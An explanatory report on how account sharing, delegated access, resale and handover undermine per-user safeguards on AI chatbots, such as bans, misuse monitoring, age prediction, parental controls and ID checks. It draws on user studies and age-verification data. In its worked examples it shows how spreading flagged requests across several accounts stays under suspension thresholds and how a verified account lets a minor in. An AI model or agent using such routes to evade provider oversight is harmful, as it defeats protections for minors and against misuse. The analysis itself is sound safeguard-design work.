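# Account sharing and delegated access as a threat to per-user AI safeguards

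## What a per-user safeguard assumes about an account

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable AI models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, usually through accounts. They have tied many of their protections against misuse to these accounts. They ban accounts, apply age rules to them, refuse them in some countries, search their histories for signs of abuse, and open restricted models to a few of them. A per-user safeguard is a protection whose decision depends on which account a request comes from. The provider sees only the account, not the user, so the safeguard works as intended only if the account stands for one known person or organisation. Account sharing, where several people use one login, breaks this assumption. Delegated access, where a person or a program acts on the account holder's behalf, can also break it, as can resale and theft.

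### From a person to a request

An account is a provider's record of a customer. A ChatGPT user logs in to her account with a password or a passkey, a cryptographic key that her phone or computer stores in place of a password. The service checks it and gives her browser a session token, a long random string that the browser attaches to every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. A developer whose software calls the model directly skips the login page, and the program sends an API key, a similar string, with each request. In both cases, the provider's server looks up the account the string belongs to and applies that account's rules. The industry loosely calls passwords, passkeys, session tokens and API keys "credentials" because each proves to a service that a request belongs to an account.

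The provider therefore receives a request and a credential, and infers who the person is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, defines authentication in its *Glossary* as the process by which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a key, to demonstrate that they are the person associated with the account. The login directly proves only possession and control. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) claims only "reasonable risk-based assurance" that today's visitor is the same as the last one. It grades logins at three levels of strength, and even the highest, which requires two factors and a key that cannot leave its device, gives "very high confidence" about who controls the authenticator. Establishing who a person is takes a separate procedure,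 identity proofing, which usually happens once, when the account is created. A correct password entered a year later adds nothing to what the provider learned then about the customer's name or age.

The inference is even weaker after login. Session tokens and ordinary API keys are bearer credentials, which work for any person or program that holds them. Writing about AI agents in NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo observe that static API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity". An access token lets an application act for a user. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services to treat that token alone as a sign that the user is present, since it may stay valid long after the user has left.

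Engineers can tie a token to a device, so that each request must include proof of a secret key stored there. A thief who copies only the token then gains nothing. This does little to stop an owner from lending the device or logging a friend in. Temoshok and colleagues say their protections are meant to prevent theft, not willing disclosure, for which "very few technical controls" exist. They note that a determined user can share any authenticator, for example by reading a one-time code aloud or approving a login prompt for someone else, and that some passkey products have a built-in sharing function. A service can look for oddities during a session, such as a new location or a different typing rhythm, but most of these signals raise privacy questions, and they are also ambiguous. OpenAI allows a customer to use one account on several devices, so a login from a second laptop is weak evidence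 that someone else is using the account.

### What the provider has to know

Some per-user safeguards work only if the provider can tell that today's requests and last month's come from the same source. Suspension is the clearest example. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke access at once, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Because the ban targets a person, the provider has to work out which other accounts are theirs. Inferring this from signals the accounts share is called account linking.

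Monitoring an account's history also requires continuity. In its European Union transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's policy violations and sends warnings. After repeated misuse, the company may disable a service or terminate the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a more elaborate system. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber misuse may receive deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then add monitoring, block more kinds of answer, invite the user to apply for special access, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The thresholds differ between products and change over time.

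Usage limits cap what an account may do in a given period, on the assumption that roughly one person uses each account. They exist largely for commercial reasons, though they also slow down anyone who wants to misuse a model at scale.

Other safeguards depend on a fact about the person, such as age or location, that has to be true of whoever is typing now. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a minimum age of 18, or higher where local law requires it, and limit use to supported countries and regions. In Europe, OpenAI admits people from 13, or from the national minimum age if that is higher, and asks for a parent's permission below 18. Its models also behave differently towards users whom the company knows or predicts to be minors. For instance, OpenAI trains them to refuse romantic roleplay with such users. Trusted access programmes, which give vetted people or organisations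 models or functions withheld from ordinary accounts, require more than age or location, because the provider has to know that the party it vetted is still the one making the request.

Other safeguards treat a request the same way whoever sends it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests from anyone. OpenAI also monitors every conversation with GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier flags text that touches on biological, chemical or cyber risks, then a slower reasoning model examines the flagged text and blocks high-risk answers. Sharing a login does not affect these checks because they ignore the account. For individual users, OpenAI says it typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans users for egregious behaviour in a very limited set of cases.

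Even if account sharing does not affect request-level checks, relying on them alone has two problems. First, as OpenAI points out in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. Second, the same request may come from an attacker or from a defender testing their own system, so the right answer depends on who is asking. In practice, request-level and per-user safeguards overlap. OpenAI's monitor is more permissive towards vetted users, within limits, and for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber help it would normally give. A mistake about who is using an account can therefore affect checks on single requests.

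### Pooling, splitting and handover

The match between people and accounts can fail in three ways, and the damage each does depends on the safeguard. In pooling, several people act through one account. In splitting, one person or organisation acts through several accounts. In handover, someone uses an account that another person opened or passed the checks for. These patterns often occur together. For example, a household that shares the father's subscription is pooling, and for everyone but the father it is also a handover.

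| Safeguard | Pooling | Splitting | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Bystanders lose access along with the offender | The offender carries on through the remaining accounts | A banned person returns through someone else's account |
| Monitoring of history | Many people's requests merge into one record | One actor's record lies in pieces | A new user inherits the old user's record |
| Usage limits | Several people divide one allowance | One person collects several allowances | Little effect |
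| Age rules | One age setting covers adults and children | A minor keeps a second account with a false age | A child uses an account that an adult opened |
| Regional limits | One account in a supported country serves people elsewhere | Little effect | The account passes to someone in an excluded country |
| Trusted access | Unvetted people share a vetted user's permissions | Little effect | The permissions pass to someone the provider never vetted |

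None of these patterns is wrongful in itself. A company that builds a customer-service tool on a model puts thousands of people behind one account, and the provider wants that business. Whether the use is legitimate depends on permission, which the provider can't determine from a credential alone. OpenAI's business terms let a customer provide accounts to end users or serve them through the customer's own application, and hold the customer responsible for everything those users do. The same terms prohibit sharing one person's login among several users and reselling or leasing access. An application can make permitted delegation visible by sending an end-user identifier, which is a code that tells its users apart. A delegation token can name both a user and the software agent acting for them. Without such a label, every case may look the same to the provider, as valid requests from one account.

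Consumer contracts are stricter. Anthropic forbids customers from sharing a login or API key, or making the account available to anyone else. OpenAI says an account is for the individual who created it, partly because sharing raises the risk of policy violations. Both companies also make the account holder responsible for all activity under the account. This clause is useful in a dispute because it settles who is responsible for a request, but it does not help the provider identify who sent it.

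Account theft differs from permitted delegation and banned sharing because the holder did not agree to it. If activity suggests that someone else has entered an account, OpenAI may restrict access as a security measure, which is separate from a temporary suspension on safety grounds. But it can be hard to tell from outside which of the two situations applies. OpenAI asks people who appeal against a warning or a closure for the dates of any suspected unauthorised access, so the holder's version of events becomes part of the evidence.

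### A threshold rule with invented numbers

A per-user safeguard depends heavily on the match between people and accounts. As an example with invented figures, suppose a provider suspends any account once an automated check has flagged three of its requests in a month as likely violations.

An actor who sends 12 flagged requests from one account reaches the threshold of three on the third request. If the actor instead sends two from each of six accounts, no account reaches the threshold and the actor keeps all six. The provider could lower the threshold to two, but it would then suspend more people who had set off the check by accident. Account linking would work better, because a provider that connected just two of the six accounts would count four flags and could suspend both.

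Pooling turns the same rule against people who have done little or nothing. Let 50 people share one account, and let each have a 2% chance in any month of sending one flagged request, and no chance of sending more. On accounts of their own, none of them could ever reach three flags in a month. If their chances are independent, the probability that the shared account reaches three is

1 − [0.98⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.02² × 0.98⁴⁸] ≈ 0.08.

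The terms in brackets are the chances of no flags, exactly one and exactly two, and 1,225 is the number of possible pairs among 50 people. The account therefore has about an 8% chance of suspension each month, even if nobody on it is flagged twice. The chance of at least one suspension over a year is about 62%. Human review would remove some mistaken flags. OpenAI reported for 2024 that the individual violations behind a termination typically came from manual review. But a reviewer who finds three real violations in a pooled record may be unable to tell that three different people committed them.

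A provider that considers a raw count unfair to busy accounts might instead measure the share of requests that are flagged. If one person sends 50 requests in a month from a private account and 10 are flagged, the share is 20%, which would trigger almost any rule. If the same requests pass through a pool that sends 5,000 in total, and no others are flagged, the share is 0.2%. The three-flag rule would have stopped this person but also cut off everyone else in the pool, while a share-based rule would probably let everyone continue, including the abuser. Sharing can therefore hide abuse and punish bystanders, and changing the threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other unless the provider can tell the account's users apart.

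## Chatbot subscriptions shared by families, friends and colleagues

People most familiarly pool access by sharing one login to a paid chatbot subscription among family, a few friends or an office. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the practice in South Korea in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, for which they surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36. They used snowball sampling, inviting their own contacts and asking early participants to pass the invitation on, and also recruited through social media and online university communities. They removed nine respondents who did not share an account. The figures therefore describe how sharers behave but cannot show how common sharing is in the population. All the respondents were adults, with a mean age of 34, and three-quarters mainly used ChatGPT.

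### Who shares with whom

In the survey, 45% of respondents shared with family, 26% with friends and 23% with coworkers. Only 8%, or 20 people, shared with strangers. Respondents reported between 2 and 20 co-users, with a mean of 2.9. About a fifth did not know exactly how many people were in their group, so even their honest answers would not tell the provider everyone who uses the account.

Song and colleagues sort the arrangements into four types by whether the owner also uses the account and whether the users split the cost.

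| Type | Who pays and who uses | How the users coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Owned-casual | The owner uses the account, pays for it and lets family or friends in for free | In conversation, sometimes with rules the owner lays down |
| Ownerless-casual | An employer pays and its staff use the account | Through workplace channels, with written rules that have little effect |
| Owned-split | The owner uses the account and friends, colleagues or acquaintances pay a part | In a group chat, mostly about payments and passwords |
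| Ownerless-split | An intermediary runs the account and bills the users, who are usually strangers | By copying what earlier users did |

Song and colleagues report whether respondents split the subscription fee, but not how many respondents fell into each type. Of the 120 owners, 36% split the fee, as did 47% of the 125 people who used someone else's account. In the interviews, owned-casual groups had two to four members, intermediaries usually put three to six people on an account, and employers' accounts served groups ranging from a team of five to a department of thirty. One team leader monitored the office account but had no control over how people used it.

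### Unwritten rules and self-censorship

Few groups discuss rules openly, because many people find the subject awkward. Song and colleagues coded 91 statements about rules from the survey's free-text answers. Of these, 63% concerned privacy, such as not reading other people's chats. Another 24% concerned keeping work separate, such as not deleting someone else's project, and 13% concerned access, such as not logging in at the same time. Many of these rules were one person's unspoken assumptions. In one married couple, one spouse thought it was fine to look at the other's chats, while the other thought even spouses should respect each other's privacy.

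Most interviewees broke the privacy rule, with 30 of the 36 admitting that they had looked at someone else's conversations. The sidebar shows every user the titles of recent chats, and opening one often leaves no trace. Some people were curious. Others wanted to check on a younger sibling, see whether anyone else was using the account, or learn how a more skilled user worded requests. One mother read what her son had written after a scolding and felt it would have been better not to know.

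Interviewees who expected others to read their chats wrote differently, which Song and colleagues call an observer effect. They phrased requests more politely and left out personal matters. They also deleted chats or used temporary ones, and some opened separate free accounts for private questions. A few instead wrote partly to impress or help their co-users. Two interviewees felt more comfortable sharing with people they hardly knew than with a brother or close friends.

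*Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a study of young people, parents and teachers in Saudi Arabia, reports on people who bought shared ChatGPT subscriptions through online advertisements and shops, then came across intimate information from earlier users. Participants described medical records, personal photographs and family messages in the shared histories.

### Why people share despite the rules

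The obvious reason to share a subscription is to save money. One owner in the Korean study let a friend in because the friend found $20 a month too much, and a member of another group paid about $4. People have more reason to share the most expensive plans. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists prices of $100, $200 and $500 a month, and one interviewee thought a Pro plan offered more capacity than one person could use. However, sharing may soon become less convenient. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that from December 2026, ChatGPT, except for Instant chat, will draw on the same allowance as OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so one co-user's programming can use up the allowance for another's ordinary requests.

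But people also share passwords for free services, so price cannot be the only reason. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) summarises a 2011 study by Kaye of 122 people, in which a third had shared their personal email password and a quarter their Facebook password. About 20% of those with a work email password had given it to colleagues. Kaye found that people thought before sharing. The same review cites Weirich and Sasse, who found that people see sharing a password as a sign of trust and refusing as a sign of distrust. Following a rule against sharing therefore means refusing a spouse or friend, which may seem worse than breaking the rule.

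Within households, convenience matters as much as trust. For *She'll just grab any device that's closer* (2016), Matthews, Liao and colleagues surveyed 99 US households about their devices, then had 25 people from households that shared devices keep a diary for 21 days, and interviewed 24 of them. The diarists recorded 591 instances of device sharing, a median of 14 each, and had not realised how often they shared their phones. All the interviewees brought up shared accounts without being asked. Much of this sharing involved no decision to lend a credential, because anyone who picks up a phone that is still logged in can also use the owner's accounts.

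Sharing between partners also changes with the relationship. Park, Faklaris and colleagues (2018), in *Share and Share Alike?*, surveyed 195 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and made separate design recommendations for couples who are starting, continuing or ending their sharing. Obada, Huang and Beznosov, in *The Burden of Ending Online Account Sharing*, interviewed 25 people who had stopped sharing at least one account in the previous year and found that stopping was a mental and social burden. One of the Korean owners had thought about changing the password but kept quiet for fear of an argument.

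*Normal and Easy* (Yunpeng Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) argues that people often share accounts at work because software designed for one user per account gives them no easy way to do a job together. According to Faklaris, the study's ranking of the most shared accounts drew on 288 survey responses. *Sharing Account Credentials*, a summary of the study by the security company Proofpoint, gives an average of 11 shared accounts per person. *'It's Problematic but I'm not Concerned'* (Wang, Faklaris and colleagues), based on interviews with 23 members of workgroups at a US university, also found sharing common, though officially unsanctioned. Sharing occurs even in hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, hospital staff explained that colleagues break policy and share logins when they lack time or a free computer.

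These studies explain account sharing better than they measure how common it is. *Understanding How People Share Passwords* (Moh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, matched its 300 US participants to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, but included only people who shared at least one account. The participants listed 981 shared accounts, 68% of them for video or music streaming and only three for email. This need not contradict Kaye's much higher figure for email, since giving someone a password once is different from using an account jointly. About half of the accounts had started as personal ones, and the owners often kept the old password when they began to share. Almost a third of participants used the same password, or a variant of it, on a personal and a shared account. When people reuse passwords this way, sharing a chatbot password can also expose their other accounts.

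A chat history is more like an email inbox than a list of watched films, because it may contain health worries, drafts and arguments. Yet one Korean interviewee said that splitting a chatbot subscription felt almost like sharing a Netflix account. People may have carried over the habit from services where sharing exposed little private information.

### What the terms say

OpenAI and Anthropic make no exception for families. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, include the rule "You may not share your account credentials" and also forbid making the account available to anyone else. Anthropic's consumer terms contain the same second ban: "You also may not make your Account available to anyone else." A husband who logs his wife in on her phone without telling her the password still breaks either company's terms, because he has made the account available to her.

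Besides the risk of misuse, OpenAI justifies its rule on the grounds that shared credentials can expose personal and payment data and that the service adapts to one person's habits. Casually sharing an account that has no single owner also breaches OpenAI's business terms. Both companies may put an account registered with a work email address under the employer's control. The employer's administrator can then gain access to the chats, including those of any relatives to whom the employee has lent the account.

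### Effects on memory and distress detection

Song and colleagues did not test safeguards, so the effects of account sharing on them must partly be inferred from how the features work. The most direct evidence concerns memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from past conversations in later ones. One of the Korean interviewees noticed that a co-user introduced himself in his prompts as a mathematics student, so she began to state her own name and subject to make the personalisation work for her too. Matthews and colleagues had warned that a personalisation system which learns from several people can produce inconsistent results or reveal private activities. ChatGPT could therefore mention one person's illness to another, or fit advice to the wrong person's age, medication or job. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers opt out of having their chats used for training, but when people share an account,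 one person's choice applies to everyone.

Mixed histories matter more when ChatGPT uses them to look for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests where the risk emerged over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. On a shared account, however, an accurate summary of what one person wrote can still mislead ChatGPT about the person now typing.

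Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is thinking of suicide, and the next day her husband uses the same account to ask about the safe dose of a medicine for their child. ChatGPT might take the question as hers, withhold details and direct him to a crisis line. He can probably get the answer elsewhere, though the delay could matter. The opposite error, missing a user who is at risk, is more worrying. The Korean sharers kept sensitive questions out of the shared account, deleted them or moved them to free accounts, so a person in distress may leave too few signs in any one history for the safeguard to connect. Ordinary chats by other family members should interfere less with the safeguard, because the summaries record only serious warning signs.

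Alerts can also go to the wrong person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and trained reviewers then decide whether to send an alert. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. To protect the user's privacy, the alert gives the general reason for concern but no chat details, so the contact for a shared account can't use those details to work out who wrote the message. A friend might check on the owner when the owner's sister is the one in danger. If a couple share the husband's account and he has nominated his wife, an alert about her own messages would go to her. The reviewers might notice that the writer doesn't sound like the account holder, or a friend's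 call might prompt the owner to ask around, but neither is certain.

### Warnings and suspensions

Larger groups are much more likely to have their account suspended when no one has broken the rules. Under the invented three-flag rule, with the same 2% chance of a flag per person, a household of three has a 0.02³ chance, or eight in a million, of reaching the threshold in a given month. For a department of thirty, the chance is about 2%. Accidental flags are therefore a concern mainly for offices, since a family's main risk is that one member breaks the rules several times.

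The owner may then struggle to find out who did it. As one Korean interviewee put it, "you can't tell who did what", and checking feels like surveillance. Appealing is also awkward, because "my brother wrote it" may be true but admits to breaking the sharing rule. The group may also lose its stored work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected user reports from November of closed accounts, some shared by teams, whose holders could no longer reach saved chats and memories. Those reports are unverified and do not show that sharing caused the closures.

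### Designing for several users

Song and colleagues want providers that choose to allow sharing to make it safer. They propose a place in the app for house rules, a sign that someone else is active, and a dashboard of each person's usage. Each chat would be private, open to the group or public, and its author could keep it private even from the account's owner. They have not yet tested these ideas with users. They also argue that blocking sharing may push people towards intermediaries that offer less privacy and support. This is plausible, since some interviewees already used such services, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot show how people would respond if sharing were blocked.

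The proposed private chats would stay private only if the service could tell a chat's author from the account's other users, which it can't do when they all share one password. Song and colleagues worry that separate profiles would oversimplify how groups use an account, but locking a chat to its author requires something similar. Matthews and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which families set up profiles and then often did not use them. A profile that anyone can select would keep users' chatbot memories separate most of the time, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whom to ban or whose friend to alert.

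If people obeyed a strict one-person rule, each account's history would come from a single user. Many people do not obey it, and providers have few technical means of stopping an account holder who is willing to share. Hospitals face a similar choice with their online patient portals. *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* explains that clinicians can recognize a relative who has a separate login, and the patient can withdraw that access, but clinicians cannot detect a relative who uses the patient's password. A separate login helps only if it is nearly as easy to get as a borrowed password. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* reports that some health systems make these logins so hard to get that patients and relatives work around the process.

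According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (2026), Microsoft is opening its Copilot assistant to every member of a family plan, where previously only the owner had access, and giving the household one shared allowance. Family members sign in with their own Microsoft accounts, so they can share a bill while the provider keeps their histories separate and can suspend one person without suspending the others. For safeguards, this looks better than visibility controls on a shared login or a ban that families ignore, although it means giving up some revenue from separate subscriptions. It would do less for strangers who only want a lower price. It also would not satisfy the Saudi parents who share a ChatGPT account with their children to read their conversations, unless the child's account came with some other form of supervision.

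## Age and identity checks on accounts that later change hands

Separate logins for family members let a provider distinguish their histories but don't establish anyone's age. Providers try to establish age or identity in two ways. In a one-time check, the customer photographs an identity document or takes a selfie, a verification company reads or estimates the age, and the provider records the result on the account. In a behavioural estimate, which requires no action from the customer, software infers from account activity whether the user is probably a minor and revises the estimate as more activity comes in.

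### Age prediction and parental controls in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model combines a user's stated age with the account's age, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

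If the model estimates that the user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the owner gave an adult date of birth and has long used the adult version. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI defaults to the teen version. The account stays open, but ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The owner receives an email and a prompt, and can correct a mistake through Persona, an outside verification company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. A teenager whose account moved to the adult version too early can use the same procedure to move it back.

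OpenAI had conceded in advance that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. The Decoder, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the system misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults. The same article counts about 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would mean about 12 million misclassified minors. OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, so the rate may have changed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, which leaves adults stuck in the teen version.

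Parents can also set limits themselves. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then turn off features such as image generation or voice and set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, but can't read the chats. If trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, OpenAI may send the parent a short notice without any of the conversation. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

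### Anthropic's age rule and photo-ID checks

Anthropic requires everyone who signs up to Claude.ai to affirm that they are at least 18. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier (a small model that scans conversations) flags the account for review. Anthropic has no teen version of Claude, so it disables the account once it confirms that the account belongs to a minor. In December 2025, Anthropic said it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age.

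New laws in some US states require app stores, including Apple's and Google's, to verify users' ages and pass the result to developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that a person whom the store lists as under 18 may be unable to open a Claude account in the mobile app or sign in to an existing one. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age, so the user has to go to Apple or Google, or to the parent who entered the age when setting up a family group. But the age comes from the app store account, so a child who borrows a parent's phone appears to be an adult.

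In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a stricter check for selected users, also through Persona. It asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic may request these when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. A spokesperson quoted by Business Today (2026) described the check more narrowly, saying it applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse. Under its July 2026 privacy policy, Anthropic may also ask users to confirm their age, but only for consumer accounts, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

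Someone who fails the check gets several attempts and can then contact Anthropic through a form. Passing does not protect the account from a later ban. An earlier version of the help page listed under-18 use and account creation from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. It also said that people had to log in to the banned account to appeal. After an account changes hands, that requirement favours whoever has the password, who may not be the person on the ID.

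Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a representative's government ID before they can use certain advanced models through its API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes splitting activity across organisations slower and more expensive. But the check covers only the representative, not everyone who later uses the organisation's API key.

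### What happens when the user changes

The result of a one-time check stays on the account when someone else starts using it. On ChatGPT, a successful check also turns off the system most likely to detect the change, because OpenAI stops predicting the user's age once the account's owner has verified theirs. Suppose a girl uses her father's account so often that OpenAI moves it into the teen version. He takes a selfie to get the adult version back. His daughter now has it too, and OpenAI will no longer try to detect that she is using the account. The rule does give adults who dislike being profiled a way to opt out.

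A behavioural estimate can respond to a new user, but it blends the people it observes. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* warns that on shared devices and family computers, a minor can inherit an adult profile. A simplified model with invented numbers shows how. Let a system give each session a score for how adult it looks, average the scores, and treat the account as an adult's if the average is at least 0.5. The father's sessions score 0.9 and his daughter's 0.2. If he accounts for a fraction *f* of the sessions, the account stays in the adult version as long as

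0.9*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*) ≥ 0.5,

which means as long as *f* is at least 3/7, or about 43%. The daughter could do more than half of the chatting and still have the adult version. If she does slightly more than that, her father gets the teen version.

A complete handover instead delays detection of the new user. If the father gives the account to his daughter after 100 sessions, she can have 133 of her own before the average falls below 0.5. A system that gave more weight to recent sessions would detect her sooner, but a visiting niece would also trigger it more often. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it weighs old activity against new, and a real model would use many signals. The designers of any system that assigns one age category to each account must still decide whose behaviour determines it.

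The same household faces a different risk on Claude because Anthropic closes accounts. A girl who mentions that she is 14 while using her mother's account may set off a review that leads Anthropic to close the account. The mother could prove her own age, but that would not show who wrote the message. If the girl never mentions her age, the review may never happen.

Parental controls also apply to an account rather than to a child. A teenager who picks up a parent's unlocked laptop during quiet hours can use ChatGPT there, and notices about the teenager's own account will not cover those chats. The parent also changes the teenager's settings from the parent's account, so anyone who can use that account may be able to loosen them.

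### How often children use adults' accounts

The best available figures on this kind of handover come from surveys of social media use. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 80% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one social media service in 2024. Of those children, 36% had their own account and 54% used a parent's or carer's, which suggests that about 43% of all children in this age group used an adult's account. Most of the platforms that eSafety questioned relied on users to give their true date of birth at sign-up, but even a perfect check at that point would have missed these children, because an adult had signed up.

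Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

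The gap of 39 percentage points between use and account ownership in the second survey is a rough upper limit on the share of children who relied entirely on other people's accounts. The true share is probably well below that, because several platforms, including YouTube, let people watch without logging in. eSafety says some children may use the accounts of parents, siblings or friends, but gives no separate figure for them.

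Children who had kept an account seldom needed to borrow an identity. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 12% had used another method, which included showing someone else's ID, and 10.9% had help from a parent. eSafety points out that children have little need for workarounds when platforms rarely check. Borrowing could therefore become more common as checks improve. Parents may not notice it. Among children who had used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

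In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed a smaller group of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same change in the law. The adolescents' use of the platforms changed little, and many said they still had access through their own, alternative or shared accounts, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026).

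In a British survey, Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, 32% of children said they had bypassed an age check, 13% with a false date of birth and 9% with someone else's login. Euronews (2026) reports that the survey covered 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. The 9% is much lower than eSafety's 54%, but the questions differ, and a child who watches videos on a mother's account may not think of that as bypassing an age check.

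None of these figures covers chatbots. Borrowing a parent's chatbot account may be less attractive, since the parent can read the conversations afterwards, but the Australian figures show how common borrowing can be when it is easy.

### Sold game accounts and rented courier accounts

Accounts that have passed an age check can be sold or rented to people who would fail it, as has happened with online games in China. Chinese players must register under their real names, and since September 2021 regulators have let minors play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Children soon began to rent adults' accounts. Tencent, China's largest games company, said in September 2021 that it had sued or sent warnings to more than 20 account-trading sites.

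Tencent had already begun to repeat its checks. Under a system it introduced in July 2021, anyone who plays for long enough at night on an account registered to an adult must pass a face scan, and Tencent treats anyone who refuses as a minor. In its results for the third quarter of 2021, the company reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Tighter time limits explain part of this fall. Tencent could also count only the minors it recognised, so it would have counted a child as an adult if a grandfather had taken the face scan for them.

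Independent evidence on the earlier Chinese limits of 2019 is less encouraging. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so a fall among minors could have gone unnoticed. The study also predates Tencent's night-time scans.

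On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, the greater danger comes from adults who obtain children's accounts. In January 2026, Roblox extended facial age checks to everyone who wants to use its chat, and it restricts conversations between age groups. Wired reported that month that eBay sellers were offering accounts already verified as children's, some for about $4. An adult who bought one could appear to be a child's peer. Roblox says it continues to monitor users after they pass the check and asks them to repeat it if their behaviour does not fit their recorded age. OpenAI does not monitor users after they pass its check.

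Delivery companies have used repeated face checks for longer, because people who can't legally work or have failed a background check have a reason to rent a courier's account. In Britain, Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats allowed couriers to send substitutes, which made it hard to tell a permitted handover from an illegal rental. The Home Office reported that two in five delivery riders its officers stopped in an April 2023 operation were working illegally.

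Uber asks drivers and couriers for a selfie at unpredictable times, compares it with the photograph on file and blocks the account if the two don't match. In 2016, after a pilot in the United States, Uber reported that more than 99% of drivers eventually passed, and that unclear profile photographs caused most of the mismatches. The pilot showed that the check rarely hindered honest drivers, but not how many shared accounts it missed.

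The comparison also depends on the photograph on file. In 2019, Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because a flaw had let unauthorised drivers add their own photographs to other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. A selfie check would have passed these drivers because it would have compared them with their own photographs.

In the summer of 2025, the three British delivery companies agreed with the Home Office to step up their facial checks. That November, immigration officers arrested 171 riders in a week-long operation. Some illegal work clearly continued, but the arrests can't show whether it had declined, because officers choose where to look and the count excludes riders the companies had already blocked. The public figures show that companies can run repeated checks on a large scale, but not how much account rental the checks prevented.

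Repeated checks make a handover harder to sustain. Suppose a chatbot provider asked for a selfie at random in one session out of 20. A buyer who could not pass would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding a check for 20 sessions, and a less than 1% chance of avoiding one for 100. The seller would have to remain available to take every selfie, which would make a one-off sale much less useful. A father sharing his account at home could easily do this, so random selfies would work better against sales to strangers than against sharing within a household.

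### Personhood credentials

Providers could also try to limit how many accounts each person can open. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The websites and the issuer should not be able to trace what the person does with it, even if they compare records.

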